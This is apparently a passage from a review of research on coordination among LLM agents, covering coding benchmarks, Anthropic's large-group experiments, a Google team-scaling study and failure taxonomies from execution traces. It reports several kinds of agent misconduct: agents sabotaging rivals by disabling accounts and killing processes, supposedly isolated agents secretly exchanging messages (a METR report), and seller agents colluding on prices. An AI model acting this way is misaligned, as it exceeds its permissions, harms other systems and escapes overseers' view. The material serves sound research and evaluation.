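The agents in the simulated town had far more freedom than most test agents, which get a short prompt, one small task and a clear score. Agents in working systems use tools, build up long histories, have assigned roles, and edit files that other agents may be changing at the same time.

Software development offers the best evidence on whether laboratory findings hold under these conditions, because automated tests can check whether the agents' combined code works.

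### Two coding agents in one project

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same open-source project. Each agent worked in its own copy and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent given both features. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate.

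Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, varied the arrangement while keeping the tasks the same. Each task consists of two requests from different developers. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to fit together, as when one agent writes a function and the other writes code that uses it. In contradictory pairs, both requests require changes to the same lines, although a joint solution exists. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final code satisfied both requests, for Claude Opus 4.8 and for the average of six setups with open-weight models:

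| Arrangement | Contradictory, Claude | Complementary, Claude | Contradictory, open-weight | Complementary, open-weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| One agent that delegates to two subagents | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Two at once, told about each other | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
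| Two at once, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Two at once, with messages and the other's request | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

Several laboratory findings reappear in working systems. In 53% of the failed complementary runs with Claude, the changes merged without trouble, but the agents had chosen different names, parameters or data formats. Either choice would have worked if both agents had made it, as with the light in Cat & Dog.

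The order in which the agents worked also mattered. Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code removed most of the gap, though the agents exchanged no messages and used about the same number of tokens. But working in sequence isn't practical for hundreds of developers, because they can't all wait for each other.

Extra information sometimes hurt these teams, although it could not hurt an ideal team. When agents working in turn could also see the history of earlier edits, the share of hand-offs in which one agent overwrote the other's work rose from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook another agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task.

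Messages between the agents helped only a little, while giving each agent a copy of its partner's request helped a lot. The larger gain doesn't show that the agents communicated better. Their prompt also told them to solve both problems together, so each could have written the whole solution alone.

Both research teams chose tasks in which the agents were likely to get in each other's way. Mediratta and colleagues excluded contradictory pairs whose separate reference solutions could be merged, so the 16% figure is not an estimate of how often parallel agents succeed in ordinary work. Agents that fail to coordinate in small tests may still coordinate elsewhere. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and acted together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also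 discusses this episode.

### Agents as tools and agents as peers

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, sending a well-defined request and getting back a result. They have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy. The coding results fit this pattern, with Claude Opus 4.8 solving 58% of pairs of contradictory requests when a lead agent delegated to subagents. When two peers worked at once without seeing each other's request, the best result was 32%, in a variant where each agent had its own message inbox and was told to settle changes with its partner before continuing. But the lead agent had seen both requests, so the gap may come from that extra information rather than from the relationship between the agents.

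Anthropic's experiments used larger groups. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a job that splits easily into independent parts. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million.

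However, the group could search anywhere, and roughly half of its finds were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories the figures are about 5 and 3 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable. Freedom to choose where to look may therefore explain much of the group's lead. A better control would give 45 agents the same freedom but no forum.

In a harder test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Anthropic measured coordination in two ways:

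- *Merged changes.* This is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) that ended up in the main version.
- *Code sharing.* For each file an agent worked on, this is the share that other agents wrote, averaged with more weight on files where the agent wrote more. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for these two models. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merged share and a fair amount of shared code.

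All the games were bad, whichever model built them, so neither measure is much evidence of quality. Assigning roles, or naming one agent as chief executive, made little difference. Describing a hierarchy in a prompt is apparently not enough to give peers the advantages of tools.

Anthropic's other experiments repeat several patterns from smaller tests:

- *Copies make the same choice.* When 30 agents started at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for a system with limited capacity made 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117.
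- *Groups overlook what only one member knows.* Four agents chose between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong one, and facts that only individuals had favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.
- *Sellers avoid price competition.* Three to eight agents that could talk privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competing sellers also match prices, so the evidence is weaker.

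One experiment gave agents incompatible goals. Three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. Agents of every model soon assumed the interference was deliberate and began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that killed the others' processes. Mythos 5 agents still reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

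Anthropic designed and ran these tests, and every agent was one of its own Claude models. It has a commercial interest in showing that newer models do better, so the comparisons between newer and older models most need outside replication. The unflattering results are easier to accept, but they may not hold for groups that mix models from different companies.

### When a team beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The study covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning. These are the average success rates in per cent for a single agent, for a team whose members worked separately before a program joined their answers, and for a team with a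 central coordinator:

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Central coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Teams of agents that debated as peers did slightly better than a single agent at web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average gain was about zero.

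Teams may have gained so much in financial analysis because one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting a stone wall, by contrast, takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the blocks, craft. The coordinated teams created separate jobs for looking up the recipe and for checking an inventory that every agent could already see. The difference between the two tasks agrees with the earlier programming experiment, in which jobs with more parallel work gained more from extra agents. The fixed token budget also put teams at a disadvantage, because every message used tokens that an agent could have used for reasoning. Teams with a larger budget might do better.

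Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The best team had a higher average score than the single agent on all three kinds of task where the single agent was below that threshold, but two of the three gains were under 3 percentage points. On office tasks, where the single agent was above the threshold, teams of peers still gained an average of 3.5 points.

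The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, they still found clear evidence that teams do better where single agents do better, as expected. They no longer found clear evidence for the effect behind the threshold, that extra agents help less where single agents already do well.

They also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate of extra work based on the execution records, not a ratio of failure rates. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

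### What execution traces show

An execution trace is a step-by-step record of the agents' messages and actions. In the best-known study of such records, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Because they ran on different tasks, these rates don't show which framework is best. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups:

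- *System design* (44.2% of failures), such as repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements or not recognising when to stop.
- *Misalignment between agents* (32.3%), such as drifting off the task, ignoring a colleague or not asking for clarification.
- *Verification* (23.5%), such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

Only about a third of the failures were problems between agents. A single agent can also repeat steps or skip a check, so the overall failure rates do not measure how badly agents coordinate.

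No one seems to have rerun the same seven frameworks in 2026, but newer studies have reused the categories. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied them to over 1,600 failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model. Verification failures were still common in software tasks. Agents often ignored the stronger model's advice when they did not decide for themselves when to consult it.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed debates and 500 successful ones, mostly about questions with known answers. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, whereas groups in the number-agreement games usually failed by stalling. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both failed and successful debates. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*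 (2026) describes a similar case among forecasting agents, in which criticism from peers eliminated a correct minority view.

Pitre and colleagues conclude that recovering from mistakes matters more than avoiding them. This is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered. Their controlled comparisons are more informative. On two sets of questions, letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agents' errors are correlated.

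### Why a trace does not isolate a cause

Labeling a behavior in a failed run does not show that it caused the failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones with Gemini 3 Flash, so repetition may be part of exploring a problem. The labels are also uncertain, because language models used as judges can assign different causes to the same failed run (*MAESTRO*, 2026).

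Changing the system and running it again is a better test. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, a framework in which agents play roles in a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a changed workflow with an extra check of the overall goal raised it by 15.6.

Studies of failed tasks also miss failures that nobody notices at the time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers only incidents, all from a system in daily use, in which no task visibly failed and every automatic monitor reported normal operation. People discovered these problems hours to months later.

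Researchers have even less control when they observe agents outside the laboratory. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a project whose agents share a goal and have their own computers, memory files, email and a group chat. Observing agents this way can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But if the agents start to cooperate better one week, the cause could be the goal, the chat, the accumulated notes or a new model.

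Large samples don't remove this problem. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) studied agents' pull requests in public software projects and found that differences between projects accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long the requests took to resolve. An agent may therefore look slow only because it works in projects where pull requests take longer to resolve.

A matched test would need a simulation of the same task. Writing the game-building experiment as a Dec-POMDP in Amato's sense would require specifying a reward for a good game and the probability that each agent sees each possible forum post or file after every combination of actions. That is hardly feasible for a 12-hour project with 80 agents. It would be more practical to save a working system partway through, change one thing, such as whether agents can read the forum, and restart the original and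 changed versions many times. This could isolate the forum's effect on LLM agents, but it wouldn't show whether simulated agents would respond the same way.
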